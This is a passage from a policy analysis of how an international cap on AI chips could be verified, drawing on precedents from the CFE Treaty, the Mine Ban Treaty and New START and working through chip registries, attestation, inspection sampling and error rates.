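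The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 covers the most items and has the weakest checks. Each member reports how many mines of each type it has stockpiled and, if possible, their lot numbers, which identify batches from a single production run. A depot with 100,000 mines can therefore take up only a few lines in the report. The treaty set up no permanent inspectorate, so other countries mostly take these reports on trust.

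Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counts 94 countries that have officially finished destroying their stocks. Greece and Ukraine are openly in breach, having missed their deadlines in 2008 and 2010 respectively, and both still have mines. Greece began sending its mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the process stopped in 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

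Governments can report and destroy tens of millions of items without much institutional machinery. This is poor evidence that anyone could verify a cap of that size. A country that had kept back 1% of its mines would have filed the same reports. Most governments had little reason to keep mines back, because they had joined to get rid of a weapon they no longer wanted. When the Baltic states wanted the option of having mines again, they left the treaty. Members of a chip treaty, by contrast, would want to own as many of the limited chips as they could.

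### What the three stocks had in common

| | CFE weapons | Chemical weapons | Landmines | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds them | Mostly armed forces | Governments | Governments | Mostly companies |
| Where they are | Bases and depots | Depots | Depots | Data centres, warehouses, shipments |
| Commercial value | Some, to allies | None | Very little | $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100 |
| What happens to them | About a quarter cut, the rest kept | All destroyed | Nearly all destroyed | Used until obsolete |

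Chips come closest to meeting the condition on location. Once a company has installed 50,000 of them in a data centre, they mostly stay there under one operator, and inspectors could treat the building much like a depot. Inspecting the building would miss chips that haven't arrived yet or have already left.

Tank fleets changed slowly enough for an annual declaration to stay roughly accurate. Between 2013 and 2014, Britain's tank holdings fell by 9% and its armoured vehicle holdings by 13%, according to the UK Government (2014). The world's stock of AI chips tripled during 2025, so a declaration made that January would have covered only about a third of the stock by December. The share that a declaration misses depends on how fast the stock grows, regardless of its size.

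That is the best argument that turnover and ownership limit counting more than the number of items does. The record of the CFE Treaty also supports this view. The signatories had no great difficulty with the 200,000 weapons that were in declared units, but they argued for years about a few thousand that had changed hands and tens of thousands that had moved.

However, this evidence is limited because all three stocks were slow-moving and mostly held by governments, so there is no example of a fast-moving, privately owned arsenal. The nearest equivalents are the regimes for nuclear material and ozone-depleting chemicals, which account for quantities instead of items.

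Politics may also explain some of the difference between these treaties and the nuclear ones. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. All three limited small stocks, but Wan and colleagues attribute their high scores to the symmetry between Washington and Moscow, each of which wanted strict inspections of the other and could insist on them. They found weaker verification in treaties with many members, even for equally dangerous weapons. The scores measure what the provisions allow, not whether inspectors would have caught a cheat, but they suggest that a chip treaty between two wary rivals could have stricter inspections than the Mine Ban Treaty, however many chips it covered.

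The number of items still affects how much inspectors can check at a single site. A CFE team could spend at most 48 hours at a declared site, which is plenty of time to check 70 vehicles parked in a yard. At ten seconds a chip, one inspector would need almost 140 hours to check 50,000 chips, even if the host laid them out on tables. In practice, the chips are inside servers that the operator doesn't want to switch off.

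## Serial numbers, declarations and notifications for millions of chips

Inspectors would have less counting to do if every chip had its own serial number and a shared database listed where each one should be. They could look up any chip in seconds, and a single chip with no entry would be evidence of a violation. New START worked this way for missiles. Computers could easily handle records for 20 million chips, but people would struggle to sort out the errors. If one record in a thousand is wrong, the database contains 20,000 errors, and many of them will look like missing chips.

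### How New START kept its records

New START's unique identifiers were simple. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, each side applied them with its own technology, and the United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers. A government could not change a number after reporting it. New START required identifiers on every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber. START I had required them only on ICBMs for mobile launchers, under the rules in the US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, presumably because those missiles are the easiest to hide.

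Both governments entered their numbers in the database within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force and updated the full set of data every six months. Notifications kept the database current between updates. When a crew took a missile out of its silo, for instance, their government had five days to report it. The US Department of Defense has published the notification form, which has spaces for the item's type and identifier, the place and date of the change, and the total number of items afterwards. If a government had forgotten to report an earlier change, the total would not match its previous figures.

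Inspectors compared the database with the missiles. They had the right to read the identifiers and to confirm that a base held nothing undeclared. Many missiles sit inside launch canisters or silos that hide the identifier, so the owner had to repeat it on the canister or near the launcher.

Each part made up for a weakness in the others. If Russia had reported only totals, it could have shown inspectors the same missiles at one base in March and at another in June. With identifiers, inspectors could recognise the missiles, and Russia would have had to explain why it had not reported the move. A missile whose number was not in the database would have been a more serious violation, because every legal missile had an entry. Inspectors could have identified it as illegal without knowing how many missiles Russia had or finding any others. A government with secret missiles therefore had to keep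 them away from every site that inspectors might visit, which were also the sites with the crews and equipment to maintain them.

The two sides exchanged 21,727 notifications and carried out 328 inspections in the treaty's first ten years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. By February 2023 they had exchanged 25,449 notifications, or about 2,100 a year, but had carried out no more inspections, which stopped at the start of the pandemic in 2020. The Federation of American Scientists thought in 2021 that notifications and satellites had been adequate without inspections. That may be true for a year or so, but a notification is only one government's claim, and the US State Department (2023) described most notifications as an aid to verification, "especially in combination with on-site inspections." Russia stopped sending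 notifications in February 2023, and the US State Department (2025) reported that Russia sent none of the required notifications or data updates in 2024, so these totals are probably close to final.

### One chip's entry in the registry

Baker describes how a similar system might work for chips. Governments would report the identifier, location and technical specification of every cutting-edge AI chip to an international organisation, and do the same for the machines that make them. He offers this to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, not as a policy proposal. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a registry in which data centre operators list the chips they own and where they keep them, and a regulator updates the entry whenever a chip changes owner. They think governments could set it up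 in less than a year.

Once such a registry opens, the factory gives each new accelerator a number and reports it before the chip leaves. New START's five-day deadline would be too slow. Epoch AI estimates that companies sold about 13 million H100e in 2025, or 36,000 a day. With five days to report each sale, about 180,000 H100e would be missing from the registry at any moment. The 48 hours' advance notice that Russia gave for new missiles is a better model.

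A cloud company buys the chip, installs it and reports its arrival. The seller has already reported the sale, so if the buyer's report never comes, someone has to find out where the chip went. A year later the chip develops a fault, and the company reports that it has gone for repair and that a spare has taken its place. Even this routine swap requires two changes to the registry. The company later sells the repaired chip, and both buyer and seller report the sale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) proposes that resellers report too, so that auditors could work out who was responsible if a chip disappeared. The entry closes when a recycler proves that it has destroyed the chip.

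Baker would also require chips of data-centre quality to stay in factories, data centres, warehouses or disposal plants, except for a limited time in transit between them. New START allowed a missile 30 days in transit. An operator who can't produce a chip might claim to have shipped it out that morning, so Baker suggests a minimum period between receiving a chip and sending it on. During an inspection, someone would watch the exits in case staff carried chips from one room to another.

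Baker counts at least five separate ways this system could catch a serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared sites, including sample checks from the registry, cameras and informants. He thinks some would each have at least a 90% chance of success. He bases these judgements on nuclear precedents, and nobody has tried the system on chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes that the registry also record each chip's declared purpose. Software would raise an alarm if a chip registered to one laboratory reported activity from another region, or if it ran for more hours than its owner's project required. New START recorded nothing comparable, and a numerical cap doesn't require this information. A cloud company may rent the same chip to several customers in a day, so its declared purpose would soon be out of date.

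The chips that companies already own are harder to register. Scher and Thiergart point out that there are millions of them and that, as far as they know, no one has tracked them centrally. New chips are easier because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. Until the old stock is registered, an unregistered chip is weak evidence of a violation, since its owner can say that it predates the treaty. The parties would have to set a date after which that explanation no longer counts. Fast growth would reduce the old chips' share of the total. If 20 million H100e went unregistered and companies added another 33 million in the first year, the old chips would already be less than 40% of the total, although 20 million H100e would still be an enormous amount of unregistered computing power.

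### What a serial number proves

A registry entry is useful only if inspectors can tell which chip it belongs to. The cheapest method is a printed number on the chip or its circuit board. Anyone can read the number once the server is open, but they can also copy it onto another chip.

A manufacturer can instead write the number into the silicon by permanently changing tiny fuses inside the chip. Nobody can peel that number off, and software can read it without anyone opening the server, so a data centre could list all its chips overnight. But the inspector sees only what the operator's computers report, and a dishonest operator could alter the software to give the expected answer. Fused numbers are therefore more useful for helping honest companies keep accurate records than for detecting cheating.

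Cryptographic attestation is meant to deal with this. The chip holds a secret number called a private key, and the registry has a matching public key, which need not be secret. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip uses its private key to compute a signature for that number. The inspector then checks the signature with the public key. Because the random number is different each time, the operator cannot replay an old answer. A correct signature shows that something holding that private key is responding now.

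Timing the reply also gives a rough location. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is probably no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server that sent the question. An operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't easily make it arrive sooner. Several servers in different places can narrow the location to a region. Verifying New START meant knowing each missile's base, but verifying a cap on national totals mainly means knowing which country each chip is in, so a region may be enough except near borders.

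All of this depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone extracts it, a computer at the declared site can respond in the chip's place while the chip is used elsewhere. According to Scher and Thiergart, Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but it is unclear how well Nvidia has protected it. They think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable governments, which are the opponents a treaty would have to worry about. They estimate that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop, and that replacing most of the existing stock would take more than a year after that. A separate security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure could be ready sooner, in one to two years, plus a year to manufacture and fit it, but technicians would have to find the existing chips before fitting it to them.

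Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for anything built into the chip. China would have to believe that Nvidia had not left a hidden way to fake the signatures, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei. New START let each side number its missiles however it liked because inspectors could read the number on the missile or its canister. With attestation, inspectors would instead rely on a calculation by hardware that one side designed.

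Attestation also doesn't detect chips outside the registry, because they never have to respond to an attestation request. Someone still has to find these chips or stop them from leaving the factory unregistered.

### Location checks in American law

American lawmakers want chip location checks for a different reason, to stop smugglers from taking exported chips to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location verification and make chipmakers report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

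Earlier texts suggest what lawmakers had in mind. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted on-site audits, timed replies to a trusted server, or regular certificates from a company headquartered in the US that it still controlled its chips. Only the timed replies need anything new in the chip or its software. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August would have given the government a year to require a location mechanism on covered chips before export.

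In July 2026 the bill looked set to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item from Senator Jim Banks's office. Late in the year lawmakers were still trying to attach it, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. By then Nvidia had announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology.

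Even if the bill passes, the United States would be far from having a chip registry. The bill covers exports, so it would add little information about chips in American data centres, which an American declaration would have to include. Chipmakers would report suspected diversion, but not every change of ownership. The government might learn that 500 chips had been diverted to another country without knowing how many chips were in the country they were meant for. China would also have reason to distrust a tracking system that Congress designed against it.

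The bill could still be a useful start. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and a fuller registry would be a smaller change for chipmakers that already answer questions about chip location.

### Ten million notices a year

Suppose that the registry covers 20 million chips and that each chip has one reportable event every two years. Owners would send

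$$20{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

notices a year. That is about 27,000 a day, while Washington and Moscow together exchanged about six. The total is roughly 4,700 times New START's yearly average.

One event every two years is probably too low. New START produced about 1.3 notifications a year for each of the 1,600 launchers and bombers it allowed, although some concerned missiles in storage and other matters. The same rate would mean 26 million notices a year for chips. New chips would add to this because each is made, sold, delivered and installed within a few months. But one notice can cover many chips. New START's form had room for several identifiers, and a company that moves 5,000 chips in one shipment could report them in a single file.

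Existing databases track many more items than this. Manufacturers make more than a billion mobile phones a year, each with a 15-digit number called an IMEI, and networks can check this number against lists of stolen devices. Most countries in the European Union have also required a unique code on each pack of most prescription medicines since 2019. The manufacturer uploads the code, and the pharmacist deactivates it by scanning it when handing over the medicine. The system covers billions of packs a year.

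Many of the medicines system's early counterfeit alerts were false alarms. They occurred because a manufacturer had not uploaded its codes in time, a scanner had misread a code, or a pharmacist had scanned the same pack twice. Chip registries would have similar problems. A false alarm in a pharmacy delays one customer, but under a treaty it could look like cheating by a rival government.

### Twenty thousand discrepancies

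Even if 99.9% of its records were correct, a registry of 20 million chips would have 20,000 wrong entries. If one notice in a thousand also contained a mistake, 10 million notices a year would add another 10,000 errors. Some of these errors would be trivial, such as a mistyped digit that software can catch. Others would list a chip in the wrong building or under its previous owner's name.

Clerks could work through the list of 20,000 discrepancies. At four hours each, this would take 80,000 hours, or about 45 people working for a year, which is a small staff for a treaty of this importance. But even if they explained 99% of the discrepancies, 200 would remain. Under New START, either government could take a discrepancy to a joint commission, which met 19 times in twelve years. A similar commission meeting twice a year would have to deal with 100 discrepancies at each meeting, and any of them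 could involve a private company's confidential records.

Errors also weaken the logic that made identifiers so useful for missiles. Suppose someone diverts $V$ chips from a stock of $S$, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of all records wrongly makes a chip look missing. The share of apparently missing chips that are really gone is

$$\frac{V}{V + \varepsilon S}$$

If errors in a registry of 20 million chips made 0.1% of them appear missing, a diversion of 100,000 chips would account for 83% of the apparent losses, and a diversion of 10,000 for only a third. A diversion of 16 chips, the lowest threshold in the published proposals, would account for less than 0.1%. For those 16 to make up even half of the apparent losses, the registry would need less than one error per million records.

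The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes inspectors draw chips at random from a single pile. Honest mistakes would be scattered across many owners, and 10,000 chips missing from one company would attract attention. The parties could therefore tolerate a small error rate for each owner and investigate anyone who exceeded it. But a government that knew the limit could stay just below it. With 10 million chips and a limit of 0.1%, it could take 10,000 without any owner exceeding the limit.

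A registry would therefore work best against large diversions. Baker wants to detect "very large numbers" of hidden or altered chips, and his rough calculations assume that a violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

### Reporting by server or rack

Owners could send far fewer notices if they reported servers or racks instead of chips. Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 chips.

| Unit in the registry | Entries for 20 million chips | Notices a year | Wrong entries at 0.1% |
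|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 20 million | 10 million | 20,000 |
| Server of 8 | 2.5 million | 1.25 million | 2,500 |
| Rack of 72 | About 280,000 | About 140,000 | About 280 |

The figures assume that every chip sits in a server or rack of the same size, and that each server or rack also has one event every two years. Even the figure in the last row is more than 60 times New START's average. A joint commission could still handle 280 wrong entries if clerks had removed most of them first.

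Under New START, a missile canister similarly counted as containing a missile from the time it left the plant where it was loaded until the missile was launched or removed for elimination. The number on the canister stood for the missile inside. A number on a sealed server could likewise stand for the eight chips inside.

A canister, though, holds one missile and is useless when empty, while a server still works with one chip missing. An operator with 100,000 servers could take one chip from each and collect 100,000 chips, a full lot even by a generous definition, while every server stayed in the registry. Repairs would give the operator a good reason to open the servers. A reseller could also break up a server and sell the chips separately, leaving the server's number on a nearly empty box.

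Losing the record of each chip's exact location matters less, because a national cap hardly depends on which slot a chip occupies or which of two neighbouring servers it is in. The total inside each server does need to be right, and a seal that shows when someone has opened the case would help with that. Each repair would then need a new seal and a notice, which would bring back some of the paperwork.

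Governments could also reduce the number of sites that report. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher and colleagues, would let owners keep their chips but have them move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e into a manageable number of monitored facilities. A few hundred large operators would make fewer mistakes than tens of thousands of small ones, if only because they could afford staff to keep the records.

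A reasonable compromise is to register servers centrally and have each operator keep the list of chips inside them. Inspectors would choose a server and then ask for its list. To stop the operator from rewriting the list at that point, the registry could store a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the list that doesn't reveal its contents. Inspectors could recalculate the code from the list they receive, and it wouldn't match if the operator had changed even one chip number.

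## Checking a sample instead of counting every chip

Once operators have finalized their lists, inspectors can pick chips at random from the registry and ask to see them, instead of checking all 20 million. If 10,000 chips are missing, a sample of about 4,600 has a 90% chance of including at least one. If only 16 are missing, inspectors would have to check 2.7 million chips for the same chance. Sampling could make a cap on millions of chips affordable to verify, as long as only large violations matter and inspectors can tell a diverted chip from a clerical error.

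### How many chips to check

Suppose that a registry lists $N$ chips, that $M$ of them are missing, and that inspectors pick $n$ at random. The first chip they ask for is present with probability $(N-M)/N$. If it is there, the second is present with probability $(N-M-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. The product of these $n$ fractions is the chance that the inspectors see nothing wrong, so the chance that they find at least one missing chip is

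$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-M}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

where $\binom{N}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ items from $N$. If the sample is a small part of the stock, each pick barely changes the odds for the next one, and $P$ is close to $1-(1-M/N)^n$. The sample needed for a detection probability $p$ is then

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-M/N)}$$

At 90% detection, the two formulas give these results:

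| Stock | Missing | Checks, exact formula | Checks, approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 missiles | 1 | 630 | 1,611 |
| 700 missiles | 10 | About 143 | 160 |
| 20 million chips | 100,000 | About 460 | About 460 |
| 20 million chips | 10,000 | About 4,600 | About 4,600 |
| 20 million chips | 1,000 | About 46,000 | About 46,000 |
| 20 million chips | 16 | About 2.7 million | About 2.9 million |

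The approximation fails for a single missile, where it gives more than twice as many checks as there are missiles. It is 12% too high for ten missiles and 7% too high for 16 chips, because both samples are more than a tenth of the stock. For larger diversions of chips, it is accurate enough in practice. It always overestimates the number of checks needed.

When $M/N$ is small, the approximation is about $2.3 \times N/M$. If $M$ is the significant quantity, inspectors need about 2.3 checks for each significant quantity in the stock. The size of the stock matters only through the ratio $N/M$. Finding 10,000 missing chips among 20 million requires checking a far smaller share of the stock than finding ten missing missiles among 700, though more items in total. If the stock grows to 50 million and 10,000 missing chips still matter, the sample has to grow to about 11,500.

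Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If a registry of 20 million chips had still listed 660,000 smuggled ones with their official buyers, about 70 random checks would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. At the low end of the estimate, the same chance would have required about 160 checks.

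The formula treats all chips alike, but a treaty would measure capacity. Ten thousand H100e could be 4,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 67,000 H20s. With a simple random sample, inspectors would need about 11,500 checks to detect the missing B200s but only about 700 to detect the missing H20s, so a violator would take the faster chips. Inspectors can remove this advantage by making each chip's chance of selection proportional to its H100e rating, in which case they would need about 4,600 checks for either type.

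### Shavit's logs and Baker's 2.5 billion chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is the main source of the idea of sampling AI chips, though it is about rules on training, not caps on chips. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. An inspector would pick chips at random, confirm each serial number, read the saved fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The owner would then have to produce records of the training run that explained the fingerprints. The inspector would need to find only one of the chips used in a forbidden run to catch it.

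Shavit assumes one fingerprint per chip every ten days on average, so a chip in continuous use has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. If a forbidden run uses $m$ chips for a year, out of a stock of $C$, his formula for 90% detection comes to roughly

$$\text{samples a year} \approx \frac{2.3\,C}{0.95\,m}$$

A run of $10^{25}$ operations would need about 314 H100s working at full speed for a year. With 10 million chips in the world, inspectors would have to sample about 77,000 a year. Shavit then supposes that chips become three times as fast, so the same run would need only a third as many and the sample would rise to 232,000. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, checking that sample would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

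Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock when he chose the figure, and companies have since sold about twice that number. His estimate would now be around 460 inspectors. Sampling also guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit, because fingerprints from the first half of a run don't show that it has broken the rule.

To verify a cap, inspectors need to check only the serial number. But a single suspect chip is weaker evidence under a cap, because a chip that isn't in its listed place may only have a mistake in its record, while a fingerprint from a forbidden run is strong evidence against the chip's owner.

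Baker uses a slight variant of the same formula and assumes a stock of 2.5 billion chips, about 125 times today's. If a serious violation requires 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips annually for a 90% chance of detecting it. He estimates that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks about 25,000 seals a year and perhaps 140,000 other items, a guess based on 250 items at each of 560 facilities. His upper estimate for chips is 3.5 times that combined total, but he argues that an economy with 2.5 billion AI chips would be large enough to afford the difference.

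With 20 million chips, Baker's assumptions require only 460 to 4,600 checks. But the number of checks depends much more on those assumptions than on the size of the stock. In 90 days, about 320 H100s could reach the limit of $10^{24}$ operations proposed by Scher and colleagues. To find one of 320 missing chips among 20 million, inspectors would need about 144,000 checks. They would have to repeat these every 90 days, for a total of about 580,000 a year, to have a good chance of catching the violation before the run ended. With a low enough threshold, inspectors would face the workload today that Baker expected only with a vastly larger stock.

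Both estimates date from 2023, and later proposals rely less on occasional spot checks. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count all the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters use their chips. If inspectors couldn't verify how the chips were being used, the operator would have to switch them off, and someone would have to keep checking that they stayed off. Verifying a numerical cap requires less intrusive checks than these.

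Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a smaller threshold does not in itself weaken a system that continuously monitors every chip, although it makes enforcement more expensive. With sampling, if the number of chips that matters falls by half, the sample has to double to keep the same chance of detecting a violation.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, from security features on the chip to whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. Several of the technical layers still need years of development, but inspectors can accept a smaller sample if even one other method works. Suppose that inspectors check about 4,600 chips, which gives them a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of 10,000 chips, and that whistleblowers would reveal such a diversion half the time. If the two methods fail independently, the chance of missing the diversion falls from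 10% to 5%. If inspectors instead checked about 1,400 chips, enough for a 50% chance of detection, the two methods together would miss a quarter of such diversions.

### Fixing the list before the draw

The two sides need to choose the sample by a random draw that neither controls. An operator who knows in advance which chips inspectors will check can prepare for the inspection. Letting the inspectors choose is also a problem, because a rival government might suspect them of picking servers they want to spy on.

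*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) solves a similar problem for auditors of secret datasets. The owner first registers a hash of every item with several independent servers. A public network produces an unpredictable random number every three seconds, and a number that appears after the registration determines which items the owner must show. Anyone can check afterwards that the owner showed the right ones. For chips, the operator would register the hashed lists in the same way, and the next random number after the inspectors arrived would determine the sample.

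The method also has to stop the operator from redrawing the sample. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, a dataset of 1,000 items contains ten bad ones, and auditors look at 100. The owner has a 35% chance of escaping detection. If the owner can secretly draw five samples and keep the best one, the chance rises to 88%. A data centre operator would get extra draws if it could see the selection, report a power failure and ask the inspectors to return next week. Karamuk and colleagues count an audit that the owner doesn't complete as failed. This is harsh on an operator with a real power failure, so a treaty might instead let inspectors seal the selected servers and finish later.

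A fair draw from the registry can't reveal chips that the operator left off it, so inspectors also need to choose chips on the data centre floor and look them up in the registry. Baker's scheme includes both kinds of inspection. The second is more directly relevant to a cap, because a registered chip that has gone missing still counts toward its country's total, whereas an unregistered chip could put the country over the limit. The same formula applies to floor checks if inspectors can choose places on the floor at random. Neither kind of inspection finds chips at an undeclared site.

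### Racks and buildings

The formula assumes that inspectors can draw each chip independently of the others. But the chips are in racks of 72, and once inspectors have opened a rack, they might as well check every chip in it. Checking 64 whole racks, or about 4,600 chips, looks like a much quicker way to get the same sample.

Whether sampling works depends on where the missing chips were. Suppose all 20 million chips are in racks of 72, and someone has taken one chip from each of 10,000 racks. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding a gap if they checked about 63 racks at random. But if the violator had removed 139 complete racks, which hold about the same number of chips, checking 63 would give them only a 3% chance. To reach 90%, they would need to check about 4,600 racks, containing more than 330,000 chips. Since all the chips in a rack would be missing together, inspectors would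 learn little more from checking all 72 than from checking one.

A missing rack is easy to see, so inspectors could use two samples. They would confirm that several thousand racks are present in the first and open a few dozen racks in the second. The first check would take little more than a walk along the aisles, although someone would still have to make sure the racks weren't empty shells.

Sampling buildings is harder than sampling chips because inspectors have to travel between them. Suppose the 20 million chips are spread over 500 data centres, with 40,000 in each, and inspectors visit 50 in a year. If all 10,000 missing chips came from one data centre, the inspectors have only a 10% chance of going there, however many chips they check at the other sites. At that data centre, a quarter of the chips would be missing, and nine checks would have a 92% chance of finding at least one chip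 missing.

The inspectors could therefore check about nine chips at each of the 500 sites, or 4,500 in total. They would have roughly a 90% chance of catching the violator, whether the chips were taken from one site or from all of them. The visits would be the main expense, although 500 a year is only about a sixth as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency makes, by Baker's figures.

Owners can create a similar problem by working together. Shavit points out that a government could make several companies contribute a few chips each to a forbidden run, so an inspection of one company would have little chance of finding it. He proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from their combined stock, which a national cap requires anyway. A treaty therefore couldn't leave the sampling to separate company audits, each designed to find a large diversion from that company alone.

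### Two or three chips to bring back

A sample of 4,600 from a stock with 10,000 missing chips contains, on average, 2.3 of the missing ones. To pass the inspection, the violator has to bring back only those two or three before the inspectors ask to see them. Sampling is almost useless if the violator has hidden the chips a two-hour drive away and inspectors announce their selection a day ahead.

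Because each chip has a serial number, an operator missing a chip selected for the sample can't substitute another H100. It would have to bring back that particular chip before inspectors check for it. Inspectors should therefore already be in the building when the sample is drawn, with someone at the exits and loading docks. Only the sites under inspection have to stop moving chips, and only until inspectors have seen the selected ones.

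The violator could also hide missing chips by reporting a false transfer. Soon after inspectors leave data centre B, it reports that it has moved 10,000 chips there from data centre A. The chips are in neither building, but the registry now lists them at a site that has just passed inspection. Baker's minimum holding period would slow this down. Inspectors should also be free to return to B the following week, so that the violator can't rely on a recently inspected site being left alone. A large transfer could also trigger a visit to the receiving site.

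Bringing chips to the inspectors avoids some of these problems but makes others worse. Shavit suggests that owners who don't want foreigners in their data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral inspection site, after removing sensitive parts such as storage drives. This would help companies protect their secrets and let inspectors check chips faster. But a violator could use the shipping time to retrieve a chip from its hiding place, so parties could use this method only if inspectors or trusted cameras first confirmed that the selected chip was in its declared building.

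### The cost of opening a server

Even a short inspection can interrupt work on many other chips, because a large training run depends on all of its servers at once. Baker assumes that each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, 4,600 checks a year would lose 460,000 chip-days, or about 0.006% of the capacity of 20 million chips, which an owner would hardly notice among ordinary breakdowns.

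The 2.7 million checks needed to find 16 missing chips would use up about 3.7% of capacity, equivalent to switching off more than 700,000 chips for the whole year. Inspectors could reduce the loss by checking several chips during one outage or by waiting until the operator opens a server for repairs. But waiting for repairs would give the operator some control over what inspectors see, because the operator decides when to open servers. Reading the numbers through software would avoid the interruption, but inspectors would have to trust the operator's computers or the security of the chips.

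*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable by governments now, but describes it as labour-intensive and hard to scale. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, 4,600 checks would need about five inspectors, not counting travel and analysis. The 2.7 million checks would need 2,700 inspectors, almost ten times the nuclear agency's 280.

No organisation yet has the job of checking samples of chips. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates detailed hardware inventories for data centres as having low feasibility because they would require a central body with the power to demand them. National agencies would also need more resources. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the US bureau that enforces chip export controls was struggling in July 2026 to carry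 out even its existing checks, with a relatively small budget and outdated technology.

### Why 18 inspections were enough for missiles

New START inspectors checked a very small sample of missiles. Only ten of the 18 inspections a year covered deployed weapons, and in each of these the inspectors counted the warheads on one missile. If one missile out of 700 carried an extra warhead, inspectors checking ten at random had a 1.4% chance of finding it. If 70 missiles each carried an extra warhead, the chance of finding at least one was about 65%, and those 70 warheads would have put a side only 4.5% above the limit of 1,550.

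These chances are for one year, and real inspectors could use intelligence to choose a suspicious base. Still, the quota would not have been enough to find a single overloaded missile. This was acceptable because one extra warhead hardly mattered, and a larger violation risked detection every year.

Chip inspectors could also manage with 18 visits, but only if the violator had taken chips from many sites. If a country had taken 10,000 chips evenly from 500 data centres, inspectors could check about 256 chips at each of 18 sites and have the same 90% chance of detecting the diversion. If the country had emptied part of one data centre, they would have less than a 4% chance of visiting it. A quota borrowed from New START would therefore give violators a reason to take chips from a single site.

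### Five mismatches in an honest country

The treaty's rule that one discrepancy raises a compliance question worked because inspectors could hardly miscount warheads. It doesn't suit a registry that contains innocent errors. Suppose nobody has taken any chips, but one registry record in a thousand wrongly makes a chip look missing. A sample of 4,600 will then contain about five mismatches on average, with only a 1% chance of containing none. If one mismatch counted as a violation, an honest country would fail 99% of its inspections.

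Now suppose another country has the same error rate but has diverted 10,000 chips. Its sample will contain about 6.9 mismatches on average, compared with 4.6 for the honest country. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Inspectors still have a 90% chance of asking for at least one diverted chip, but they won't know which of the roughly seven mismatches are diversions and which are errors.

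Inspectors therefore need a decision threshold, the number of mismatches at which they treat the result as evidence of a violation. A low threshold produces false alarms, and a high one misses violations. For a sample of 4,600 and an error rate of 0.1%, the trade looks like this:

| Alarm at this many mismatches | False alarm in an honest country | Alarm if 10,000 chips are missing | Alarm if 100,000 chips are missing |
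|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 49% | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | 10% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 2% | 16% | Over 99.9% |

A threshold of ten works well for a diversion of 100,000 chips, but no threshold in the table works well for a diversion of 10,000. At that size, the parties would have to accept either frequent false alarms or a good chance of missing the diversion.

A larger sample helps, because random variation grows more slowly than the number of checks. With about 44,000 checks, the honest country averages 44 mismatches and the violator 66. If inspectors raised an alarm at 56 mismatches, they would catch the violator about 90% of the time and wrongly accuse the honest country about 5% of the time. That sample is almost ten times as large as the one the detection formula gives. Neither Shavit's nor Baker's estimate includes this extra work, so at this error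 rate both could be much too low for a cap. The problem is smaller for Shavit's purpose, because a clerical error wouldn't create a fingerprint of a forbidden training run.

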